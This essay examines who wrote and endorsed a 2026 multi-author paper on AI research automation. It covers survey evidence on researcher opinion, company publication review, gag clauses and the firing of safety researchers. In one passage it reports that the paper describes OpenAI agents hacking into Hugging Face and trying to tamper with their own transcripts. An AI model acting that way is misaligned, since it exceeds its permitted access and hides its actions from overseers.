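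The paper's best-known number needed no inside information at all. To estimate how quickly AI progress might accelerate, Chan and colleagues let *A* stand for the quality of AI software and *E* for the amount of research effort, and assume that

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) · *E*^λ

Here λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If AI systems do all the research, better software means proportionally more effort, so *E* = *kA* for some constant *k*. Substituting this into the equation makes the growth rate of *A* proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Progress therefore speeds up if λ is greater than β, which the authors write as *r* > 1, where *r* = λ/β.

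They average estimates of λ and β from the study by Ho and Parker Whitfill and get 1.40 and 1.01. The difference of 0.39 means that each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76), or about 17 months. By then progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

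An economist could do this calculation in an afternoon with published numbers, and the authors acknowledge its weaknesses. Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* for three areas of AI research. In two of them, the 90% credible interval includes values below 1, which would mean that progress slows down instead. Companies were also rapidly adding computing power during the period the estimates cover, which may make research effort look more productive than it was.

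Chan and colleagues acknowledge that better estimates would need data on how companies divide their research budgets among staff, computing for experiments, and computing to run AI researchers. They suggest that governments consider making companies report this data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft presumably have it already. It would have been their employees' most useful contribution to the paper, but the paper doesn't include it, probably because they weren't free to publish it. They may still have helped by telling their coauthors which figures a company could realistically report.

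### When expertise is also an interest

Clark co-wrote *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the Anthropic report from which Chan and colleagues take the 80% figure. As an Anthropic co-founder, he can find out how the company counts approved code, and he presumably owns part of the company. Anthropic sells AI systems that write code, so reporting that they write most of its own code is good advertising. Clark didn't co-write the later report containing the 26% figure, but it also came from Anthropic.

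Citing either report is fine, since nobody outside Anthropic could have collected the numbers. A coauthor's inside knowledge counts as expertise when he uses it to explain a measurement or its limits in terms that other people can examine. He has an interest to declare when readers must take his company's word for a figure that makes its products look powerful. Both points apply to Clark and the 80% figure. The reference list names him as an author of the report and the front page gives his employer, but readers have to connect the two themselves, and neither mentions shares.

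It is harder to predict which way such an interest pushes. A company that wants customers and investors may exaggerate how much research its systems do, whereas a company that fears regulation may play it down. For *AI Researchers’ Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed twenty-five researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025, and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than the staff of frontier laboratories. Twenty-five interviews can't show whether laboratory staff were less sceptical because they had seen systems that the academics hadn't, because people who expect explosive growth go to work at laboratories, or because people come to expect it once their pay depends on it.

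Some of the evidence in the intelligence-explosion paper is unflattering to the companies. Pachocki put his name to a paper that describes OpenAI's agents hacking into Hugging Face and trying to tamper with their own transcripts, and reports that GPT-6 failed research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete. OpenAI had already made these failures public, so he revealed no secrets, but a paper written to promote the company would probably have said less about them.

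Some authors who don't work for companies also have something to gain. Chan and colleagues recommend that policymakers consider funding outside organisations to measure AI research automation, and cite a paper by Chan, Hilary Greaves and three others on measuring it. If governments took the advice, researchers like them could expect more funding and attention. This is a much weaker interest than owning part of a company, and anyone who recommends research in their own field has it. But a declaration of interests could cover both kinds in two sentences.

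### Signs of real work

The paper has no contribution statement, but a reader can check whether its authors had worked on the subject before. Sixteen of the paper's ninety-two references have at least one of the twenty-two authors among their own, and several of these correspond closely to particular passages.

| Subject of the passage | Authors whose earlier work it cites |
|---|---|
| Measuring how far companies have automated research | Chan, Greaves |
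| Rapid progress through software alone | Davidson, Eth |
| Whether tasks that are hard to automate would hold progress back | Davidson, Korinek |
| An automated system that wrote a paper accepted at a workshop | Clune |
| Pausing particular AI workloads in data centres | Bengio, Sastry |
| Requiring AI systems to follow the law | Winter |

The clearest case is Davidson and Eth's 2025 report for Forethought, *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, in which they argued that sceptics focus too much on how fast AI systems could design better chips, because better software on existing hardware might be enough. Chan and colleagues build their paper around the same distinction between better chips and better software, so at least one of Davidson and Eth very likely influenced the text.

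But the drafters could have borrowed the distinction from the report and invited its authors afterwards, for a quick read and the use of their names. An author may also be cited as a result of joining, since coauthors often suggest their own work. Five of the twenty-two, Barto, Bariach, Graepel, Hammond and Horvitz, don't appear in the reference list, but that doesn't show they did little. Barto, for example, could have corrected from memory the paper's explanation of how models can learn by making their own attempts at a task and finding out which succeed.

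A name on a particular section is better evidence of endorsement than a name on the whole paper, because readers can ask that person about the section. The intelligence-explosion paper doesn't name who wrote each section. Even when a section is signed, a senior researcher may have put her name on a chapter that an assistant wrote, for the reasons participants gave Solen and colleagues.

If coauthors published their drafts, readers could see who changed what. A file history could show that one person rewrote the policy section and another only opened the document once. It would miss an economist who pointed out a fatal mistake by phone, and it would overstate the contribution of someone who made many small corrections. It may not even show who wrote the text. Lozano describes commercial editing services that analyse a client's data, interpret the results and write the text, in one case from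 no more than "a rough theme". The file history would attribute all that work to the client.

Authors can also show that they know a paper by defending its details in public. According to 董, Hinton wrote on X on 3 October that the idea of an intelligence explosion was old, but that many frontier researchers had only recently come to believe it could happen soon. Someone who had read only the abstract could have written that. An author would show more knowledge of the paper by explaining why the calculation starts from a doubling time of 4.5 months, or what would happen to the five-week figure if *r* were 1.1.

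This is close to Budker and Jackson Kimball's test of whether an author can explain and defend the whole paper. A good speaker with a briefing note might pass it without having done any of the work. An author who did much of the work might stay silent because she dislikes interviews or because her company's communications staff decide which questions she may answer.

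## Whether the authors agree, and whether the field does

Someone who worked hard on a paper may still disagree with parts of it and keep quiet about that once the paper is out. Even if all the authors agree with it, most researchers in their field may not. Readers of a long author list can easily confuse these two kinds of agreement. Checking for both requires asking the authors privately and separately asking researchers whom the drafters didn't choose.

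### What *Lancet* authors thought of their own papers

For *The hidden research paper* (2002), Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*, picked ten research articles from his journal and wrote to all fifty-four authors. He asked each of them six questions about what their study meant. Thirty-six (67%) replied, and he compared their answers with one another and with the printed article.

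When Horton asked directly, authors often admitted important weaknesses that they had left out of their article. They frequently disagreed about how important their findings were, what followed from them, and what research should come next, and the articles usually omitted these disagreements. Horton concluded that a research paper "rarely represents the opinions of those scientists whose work it reports".

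That is a strong conclusion to draw from ten hand-picked articles, especially when a third of the authors didn't answer. Horton also didn't ask whether the authors accepted their article's claims. An author may think the sample was too small, let her colleagues leave that out, and still believe the result. His study is good evidence that authors have doubts readers never see, but weaker evidence that they put their names to claims they reject.

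In an earlier account of the study, in the Peer Review Congress' *2001 Abstracts* (2001), Horton also wrote that people who had done less of the writing were more critical of their study's design, and that the published articles left their criticism out. If that were true of AI policy papers, readers would have reason to worry about any paper with two drafters and twenty reviewers. But he had complete answers from only five of the ten groups, and the abstract of the 2002 article doesn't repeat the claim.

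Two other studies presented to the Peer Review Congress bear on the same question. Graham Mowatt and Jeremy Grimshaw surveyed the main contacts for 362 Cochrane reviews, which summarise the evidence on medical treatments. For 31 of the reviews, the contact said that not all the authors would feel comfortable explaining the main conclusions in a talk. Since one person answered for each group, the true number may be higher. Lydia Vos and John Overbeke asked 310 authors in a Dutch medical journal to describe their contributions. Only six mentioned approving the final version, the item closest to agreement in the medical editors' criteria for authorship. Most of the others had read that version but didn't think to say so.

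### Why people signed the pause letter

Nobody seems to have put questions like Horton's to an AI safety paper's authors. The closest work is a study of people who signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI training. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, wrote the letter, which collected more than 50,000 signatures in under two months.

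For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), emailed 143 of the earliest signatories that spring. Thirty-seven contributed, and the students spoke to twenty-one of them in person. The institute had approached hundreds of experts before it published the letter, so these early signatories helped give the letter its credibility.

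Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and few said they had signed because they agreed with all or even most of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the letter's request and the reasons given for it were both wrong. One anonymous signatory hadn't read all of it. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter described.

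They signed for other reasons. Some wanted to give companies an excuse to be careful, while others wanted to alert regulators or the public. Baeza-Yates saw that the letter could have an effect because of who else was signing, which suggests that well-known names can attract more signatures whatever the text says.

Vardi's signature didn't even mean that he agreed with the letter. But the signatories who contributed to this study all thought that AI development was moving too fast, and none thought that governments could leave AI entirely to the free market. An official who took the list of signatures to mean that many experts want AI companies to slow down would have been right about these signatories, but almost none of them expected a six-month pause to work.

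Struckman and Kupiec wrote their paper for a university course, and nobody peer reviewed it. About three-quarters of the people they emailed didn't contribute, and those with reservations may have been more eager to explain themselves. The interviews date from a few weeks after the release of GPT-4, so they show what these people thought in 2023. Coauthors probably agree with their text more than these signatories did, since coauthors can ask for changes before publication and the institute didn't consult the signatories about the wording.

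Andrew Barto, one of the people interviewed in 2023, told the students that AI companies needed strong regulation but that it "should not inhibit research". Three years later he became an author of the intelligence-explosion paper by Chan and colleagues. InfoCom reported that the paper's proposals include monitoring high-stakes research experiments and being able to stop them. Barto may have changed his mind as AI systems became more capable, he may count experiments inside a company as industry and not as research, or he may disagree with that proposal. The paper has no authorship note to help readers decide.

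Public cases of a coauthor disowning part of an AI safety paper are hard to find. The three chain-of-thought paper coauthors who disagreed openly about GPT-6 Astra didn't reject anything in the paper. The lack of such cases doesn't show that coauthors agree, because an author who disowned a recommendation would have to explain why she had let her name appear on the paper.

### Twenty-five interviews about automating AI research

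Interviews by Field and colleagues in 2025 provide more evidence about researchers who are not on the lists. The interviewers asked whether AI systems would take over AI research, and what would happen if they did. They invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed. They found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement (AI systems designing better AI systems) and eight through workshops at machine learning conferences. The other ten came through recommendations and through contacts from MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers and also funded the study. Of the 25, seven worked at frontier laboratories, four had done so in the past, nine were at universities, and five were at other companies or nonprofits.

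Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. That is a large majority, but only about one in seven of those invited took part, and worried people may have been more willing to talk. Suppose that a worried researcher was *k* times as likely as an unworried one to accept the invitation. If a share *s* of the people interviewed are worried, the share of worried people among everyone invited is

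*p* = *s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*))

With *s* at 0.8, *p* is 67% if *k* is 2 and 57% if *k* is 3. Most of the 182 would still be worried unless the difference in willingness was very large (*k* above 4). How the 182 were chosen is a bigger problem, because many of them had written about the subject or gone to workshops on it. One doctoral student told the interviewers that most AI researchers don't even think about it.

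The paper's abstract also sounds firmer than its results. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 expected companies to keep their most capable research systems increasingly for internal use. According to the results, half of the twenty people who clearly addressed the question expected this, which makes ten. The abstract lists concentration of power among the most frequent concerns, but it came up in only six interviews, while seventeen people worried that society would adapt too slowly. Field did most of the sorting of answers into themes alone, and Claude, Anthropic's AI system, classified people's positions for the charts. Nobody measured whether a second reader would have sorted the themes in the same way. (The paper has an authorship puzzle of its own. It lists three authors but sometimes slips into "I" and "my", and its acknowledgements thank one of the three, Raymond Douglas, for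 helpful feedback. That may be left over from a draft with fewer authors.)

Laboratory and university researchers differed over how research could be automated, as well as when. Most of those at frontier laboratories saw a fairly clear path through steady improvement. University researchers were more likely to see major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome, though one professor saw nothing to stop AI systems from doing a doctoral student's work. All the laboratory researchers said that their colleagues discussed the subject regularly and that their employers encouraged it. One doctoral student said that anyone who raised it at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

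If the academics in these interviews were typical, the intelligence-explosion paper's twelve university authors are unusual, and the names of Oxford, Cambridge and Toronto on its front page don't show that academics in general share their concern. Opinions may have changed since the interviews. Field and colleagues mention that ICML held a workshop on recursive self-improvement in 2026.

### Larger surveys

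The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers from the 2023 round. AI Impacts collected the answers for the newest round in December 2024, and the results appeared in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the organisers sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at six leading conferences and journals in 2023. They received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake.

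Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Across three versions of the question, 51% put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. On the general version, the median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023.

The formula for the interviews also applies here. If researchers who gave at least 10% were twice as likely to reply as the rest, their share among everyone invited would be 34% rather than 51%. If they were half as likely to reply, it would be 68%. Either is possible. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys like these may attract too many people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve, and such people could be more or less worried than average.

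Small changes in the wording of a survey question make a surprising difference to the answers. AI Impacts asked when there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when there would be an even chance that every occupation could be automated. The figures below for the first two rounds come from the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and those for 2024 come from Portfolio.

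| Year of survey | Machines better at every task | Every occupation automatable |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

A machine that could do every task better and more cheaply than a person could presumably do every job. Yet in the newest round the dates for these two milestones are fifty-six years apart, and the organisers don't know why the gap is so large. Researchers who accept one sentence may therefore not accept a close paraphrase, which is a reason to be careful when rewording a paper's claims in a press release or summary.

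Surveys also show that worry and optimism often go together. In 2023, 68% of participants thought good outcomes from machines of this kind were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Many of them could honestly put their names to a paper that warns of catastrophe or to one about the benefits.

Experts on AI risk disagree about which risks matter most. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers at MIT and elsewhere surveyed 272 experts in three anonymous rounds in late 2025. The experts could see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the panel thought 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The definition of catastrophe was broad and included losses of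 over $100 billion, which a bad hurricane can cause. When the experts listed their three main concerns, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists. Someone drafting a paper about any one of the leading risks could probably find twenty panel members to sign it, even though most of the panel did not put that risk in their top three.

The most recent survey is much smaller. The website Cybernews questioned 103 people online between 1 and 9 October 2026, starting three days after the intelligence-explosion paper came out. All of them had published or contributed to papers on AI, including preprints, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Even if Cybernews had chosen them at random, each percentage could be wrong by nearly ten points through chance. But Cybernews asked directly about self-improving AI, and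 respondents could have read the paper by then.

### The intelligence-explosion paper, claim by claim

The table compares Chan and colleagues' main claims with what other researchers have said. The questions rarely match the paper's wording, so the last column is a judgement.

| Claim in the paper | What other researchers said | How widely shared |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems could take over AI research | Only two of Field and colleagues' 25 clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement; 2.9% in the Cybernews survey said it would never happen | Widely |
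| This could happen within a few years | In the Cybernews survey, 26.2% said AI could already improve itself, 21.4% expected it within two years, and 35% expected it to take three to 25 years | Contested |
| It could cause an intelligence explosion | Sixteen of the 25 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth | Contested |
| It would be a grave risk | Twenty of the 25 said so; 63.7% in the Cybernews survey found a major risk to humanity within five years very or somewhat plausible | By most of those asked, in small samples |
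| Companies should have to report how far they have automated research | Almost all of the 25 favoured some form of transparency | Probably widely |
| Governments should consider limits on how fast capabilities grow | The 25 were split on fixed limits; nearly 40% in the Cybernews survey wanted to slow the most advanced AI | Contested |
| AI progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half | No survey | Unknown |

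The 26.2% who think AI can already improve itself seem to go further than the paper does, but part of the disagreement about dates may be about definitions. Cybernews counted a system as self-improving if it contributes to a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human help. Some people may have said yes because AI systems now write much of the code for their successors. Chan and colleagues could agree with that and still call an intelligence explosion uncertain.

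On transparency, the interviews are closer to the paper. Interviewees most often suggested compulsory reports on how far companies have automated research and more visibility into the systems that companies use only internally. The paper's proposals are much the same. Five interviewees clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits. One of them argued that any threshold set now would look silly later, because AI might pass it without doing any harm.

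People who were sceptical of fixed limits also objected that the more precisely a government defines a limit, for example as a score on a particular test, the less it has to do with the danger it is meant to prevent, and that a vague limit is hard to enforce. Some thought enforcement would need unjustifiable surveillance. The paper proposes limiting the pace of progress, which isn't quite the same as a fixed limit on what AI systems may do, but a government would run into the same difficulty when it tried to measure the pace.

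Support for slowing AI development depends on the proposal. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. This may be the Cybernews survey, with those who wanted to stop and those who wanted to slow down counted together. Either way, favouring a slowdown in general is different from favouring a law that imposes one. Most respondents to the Cybernews survey were also more worried about how humans would use AI than about losing control of it, and almost half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

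None of these surveys asked about the paper's more specific proposals, such as placing independent auditors inside companies. The estimate that progress could speed up tenfold is even harder to test by survey, because it depends on the returns to research effort, which few researchers have studied. A poll of thousands would mostly collect guesses, so a better study of those returns would be more useful.

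Surveys have also reached very few people inside frontier laboratories. Field and colleagues spoke to seven current employees, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* had nine on its panel. AI Impacts thinks its sample contains too few of them, because the companies now publish less at the conferences where it finds people to invite.

Someone could easily fill part of this gap. The Forecasting Research Institute questions a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and others every month, according to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, and recent rounds have covered AI research and development. The institute could put the paper's recommendations to the panel word for word. Chan and colleagues could also vote on the recommendations anonymously. An anonymous vote would be most helpful to the four authors who list an AI company, since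 they may not be free to say in public which recommendations they reject.

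## What laboratory employees are free to sign

A researcher at a frontier laboratory usually can't publish a paper, or add her name to one that others have written, until her employer has read it, a check usually called publication review. A paper can lose some of its authors or recommendations as a result, and readers rarely find out.

### How a company reviews a draft

Companies usually review drafts in much the same way, though the details differ. The employee sends the draft to her manager, who looks for mistakes and for anything the company would prefer to keep private. Lawyers look for trade secrets and for sentences that someone could quote in court. Communications staff consider how the press might report the paper. Any of them may approve the draft, ask for changes, hold it back until a product is on sale, or tell the employee to take her name off it.

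The company has a lot to lose from a careless paper. A published training method may save a rival months of work. If a company's own scientist writes that its product is dangerous, an injured customer's lawyer can read the sentence to a jury. A chief scientist who signs a proposal for licences makes it harder for colleagues to lobby against them.

Employers have a good case for reviewing some of what their researchers publish. Researchers don't always notice that a harmless-looking graph reveals the size of a model, and a team that finds a way to extract private data from a product should give the company time to fix it before publishing. Competition law is a less obvious reason. When employees of rival companies jointly recommend that everyone slow down, the text may look like an agreement between competitors to restrict what they sell, so a company lawyer should read it. The case is weakest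 for opinions. A recommendation that governments inspect laboratories reveals no secrets, and a company that removes it is mainly protecting itself from inspection.

A joint paper is harder to get approved when its authors work at several companies. Suppose reviewers at three laboratories would each accept a given recommendation 70% of the time, and decide independently. All three would accept it only about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). Otherwise, the drafters must weaken the recommendation or leave some names off the paper.

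### What Google changed

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who then co-led Google's ethical AI team, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with colleagues inside and outside the company. They argued that developers were neglecting the environmental and social harms of ever-larger language models. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. She set conditions for staying, and Google replied that it accepted her resignation, although she says the company fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the researchers had submitted the paper for review only a day before it was due and had ignored relevant research.

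"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" came out in March 2021 with four names, including the thinly disguised "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Readers know from the acknowledgements that seven people did the work and that an employer required some of them to remove their names. The paper mostly reviews other research and adds an argument, so it is closer to a position paper than to a report of new findings.

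Google also edited findings. "Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" showed that a language model can reveal passages from the text it learned from. On 8 February 2021, one of its authors, Nicholas Carlini, wrote to hundreds of colleagues to complain of "deeply insidious" edits by company lawyers, according to a Reuters report published that month by ARY News, *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt*. By his account, the lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks". They had also made the authors delete references to Google's technology, the words "breach" and "sensitive", and the finding that the model leaked copyrighted material.

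Google denied that its lawyers were trying to control the paper's tone. It said it had no objection to the subject but had edited the text thoroughly because it found some legal terms used inaccurately. That is a fair reason to query "breach", which has a legal meaning, but a poor reason to change "concerns", and it does not explain why a finding had to be removed.

Carlini's email is a first-hand account of Google's lawyers editing a paper with twelve authors, several of whom worked at universities or other companies. The lawyers were therefore editing sentences that people outside Google would also sign. That paper reported an experiment, but similar accounts are hard to find for policy papers with authors from several laboratories. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a phrase such as "might prefer" in the chain-of-thought paper came from its authors or from a legal department.

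The email was part of a wider argument at Google. In December 2020 Reuters had reported that the company had introduced an extra review for dozens of "sensitive topics", including China and bias in Google's own services. For at least three AI papers, reviewers had told the researchers not to cast Google's technology in a negative light. According to ARY News, Dean told staff at a February meeting that this review "is and was confusing". Managers promised a questionnaire to help scientists through it and said that most papers wouldn't need extra vetting.

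Four years later, the pressure seems to have come more from competition than from bad publicity. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting and could hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. DeepMind said its teams could still publish and contribute to the wider field. Carlini had left for Anthropic the month before, and wrote on his website that he and DeepMind's leadership disagreed about publishing his kind of security research. Both accounts concern research findings, and a company that delays a technical result for six months may not object to its staff signing a policy paper.

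### Freedom to publish at OpenAI

Miles Brundage, the corresponding author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, left OpenAI in October 2024, writing that he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish. OpenAI had become so prominent, and so many people checked what it put out, that he found it hard to publish on everything he thought important. He accepted that a company may reasonably limit what its staff publish, and had helped write OpenAI's own rules, but the limits had become too tight for him.

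Fifteen months later he published *Frontier AI Auditing* with forty-seven coauthors, none of whom listed a frontier laboratory as an affiliation. They may have left out laboratory staff on purpose, since a paper on auditing looks better without the people auditors would inspect, or laboratory staff may have been unable to join. The author list fits both explanations equally well.

Complaints about OpenAI also concern its research on jobs and the economy. *Wired* reported in December 2025 that the company had become more reluctant to publish work showing that AI might harm the economy, and that at least two members of its economics team had left. One was Tom Cunningham, whom Chan and colleagues later thanked in the intelligence-explosion paper. In a parting message, he described a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. OpenAI rejected the criticism and said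 that its economists did rigorous work. Its strategy chief told staff that because OpenAI was so involved in changing the economy, it should build solutions as well as publish on hard subjects.

An estimate of how many jobs AI will replace falls between a finding and a position. It is a finding, but legislators will quote it when they propose a tax on automation.

### Contracts that forbid criticism

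Review applies to what an employee writes while she works for a company, but some contracts also restrict what she may say after she leaves. In May 2024 *Vox* reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's shares, and that he was embarrassed by the clause and hadn't known about it. OpenAI then released former employees from the promise. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned that spring, said he had given up his equity to keep the right to criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

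The next month Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter known as "A Right to Warn". Six of the thirteen were anonymous. The Hill reported that they complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address those concerns. They asked AI companies to stop making agreements that forbid criticism about risks. OpenAI answered, in a statement quoted by Engadget, that rigorous debate was crucial and that its staff could already use an anonymous hotline and a safety committee that included board members.

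Google DeepMind was still using such a clause in Britain that year. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who resigned in October 2026 over Google's military work, published part of a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024, which he said "forbids any criticism forever". The same day, 21 October, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, told the BBC that she had resigned for similar reasons and that in principle she could never criticise Google. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that other British staff then checked their contracts, and some found the same words.

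In a partial concession, a Google executive told staff on 30 October that the company wouldn't enforce the clause against people who leave. Google has also dropped the lifelong part from new employees' contracts, but these still forbid disparagement during employment, and existing contracts are unchanged. Staff want the clause removed altogether. One told *The Washington Post* that an unenforceable clause can serve only to intimidate people, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*.

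These clauses matter for coauthored papers because an author who works for an AI developer criticizes her employer by signing the statement "developers are taking unacceptable risks." Even a cautious employee can sign "governments should prepare for rapid progress" without worrying about her contract, since that statement doesn't criticize developers.

### The dismissal of two lead authors

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, were first authors on the chain-of-thought paper and had joined the company after writing it. The third, Jasmine Wang, was also one of its forty-one authors.

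*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* article carried by Hindustan Times, reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about its models' design to an outside safety researcher, whom Balesni says investigators identified as Ryan Greenblatt. The company said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it hadn't dismissed them for speaking out. All three deny sharing confidential information and say they never received a written explanation. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters.

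The three researchers gave different accounts of why OpenAI fired them. Korbak wrote on X that someone at OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the outside organisation investigating the attack on Hugging Face. He was OpenAI's main technical contact for that investigation, and replied that talking to METR was his job (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces his post). Wang said OpenAI had cited her repeated access to an executive's email. She had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and a spokeswoman later said the access itself wasn't the problem. Balesni claimed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

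OpenAI's research leaders replied that the investigation had uncovered a more serious breach of trust than the researchers' public letter described. They gave no details, because they generally keep such matters private, so an outsider can't decide who is right. In the same note, quoted at length in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they said they had championed the three researchers' voices and would continue to forgive mistakes made in good faith.

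The dispute involved a draft policy proposal, not a finished paper under review by a company lawyer. During the summer Greenblatt had written a proposal that companies avoid model designs that do more of their reasoning out of sight. By August Balesni and others at OpenAI had written something similar. Balesni says he removed OpenAI's secrets from it and had permission to discuss it with Greenblatt. Large coauthored papers depend on this kind of exchange, in which people at rival organisations send each other unfinished drafts and argue about them.

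In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner later said that his alleged leak was a document about safety and security measures that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. OpenAI has disputed many of his claims about its work.

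The three researchers wrote in their letter that they had acted "within the working norms of the time" and that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, as Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports. They also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with outside assessors, but in November the company signed an agreement with four of them, including METR. The effect on employees is harder to see, because if a researcher decides it's safer not to answer when someone at another organisation sends her a draft, her name will just be missing from the paper.

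### What whistleblower law protects

British law already limits clauses like DeepMind's. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term in a worker's agreement that would stop her from making a protected disclosure. For a disclosure to qualify, she must reasonably believe that it is in the public interest and tends to show a specified failure, such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety.

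California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American state law written to regulate frontier developers. Its strongest whistleblower protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated SB 53. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could contribute to a single incident causing more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. These employees may report to the state's attorney general, to a federal authority, or to people in the company with the power to act. Large developers must also give staff an anonymous way to report internally.

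Neither law gives authors much protection. "Governments should consider a limit on how fast capabilities grow" is an opinion, not a report of a crime or a danger at a particular company. SB 53's list of recipients also leaves out journalists, private evaluators such as METR, and the readers of a paper. The law would protect a safety researcher who told the attorney general that a model was about to cause a disaster, but if she coauthors a mild position paper, she has to rely on her contract and her employer's tolerance.

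### *Pacing the Frontier*

In July 2026 a large number of laboratory employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

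*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list saved on 28 July, the day the list came out. The copy has 1,134 signatories, of whom 867 gave a name and 267 (24%) were anonymous. By the next day, Fortune (2026) was reporting more than 1,200. The table compares the four companies with the most signatories. Andrew Trask calculated the shares from slightly later counts and LinkedIn employee numbers, and thezvi quotes his calculation in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

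| Employer | Signatories on 28 July | Share of staff | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% | endorsed the letter |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% | endorsed the letter |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% | no endorsement reported |
| Meta | 62 | not given | no endorsement reported |

Signing was most common where the chief executive also signed, perhaps because employees felt safer doing so, or because people who worry about rapid progress choose to work at Anthropic. The Google figure is too high, since Trask seems to have divided by the number of DeepMind staff alone, though some signatories work elsewhere in Google.

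An anonymous signature does not show who the signatory was hiding from. Some may have feared a manager. Others may have wanted to avoid reporters, online abuse or an argument with a future employer. Dozens of the anonymous signatories work at Anthropic, whose chief executive also signed, so fear of punishment seems an unlikely reason for them to withhold their names, though they may have signed before they knew he would. One prominent OpenAI employee appears only as "Roon", the name he uses on X. He said he had given his real name and the organisers thought the pseudonym was "cooler".

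If people stay anonymous partly because they fear their employers, anonymity should be more common on letters that criticise employers. Six of the thirteen people who signed "A Right to Warn" (46%) were anonymous, about twice the share on the 2026 letter. That fits, but the sample is very small. Even if each of them had been only as likely to stay anonymous as the 2026 signatories, there would have been about a 6% chance of six or more doing so. Some people may have been too nervous to sign even anonymously, since that presumably meant trusting the organisers with their identity, and neither letter can show how many.

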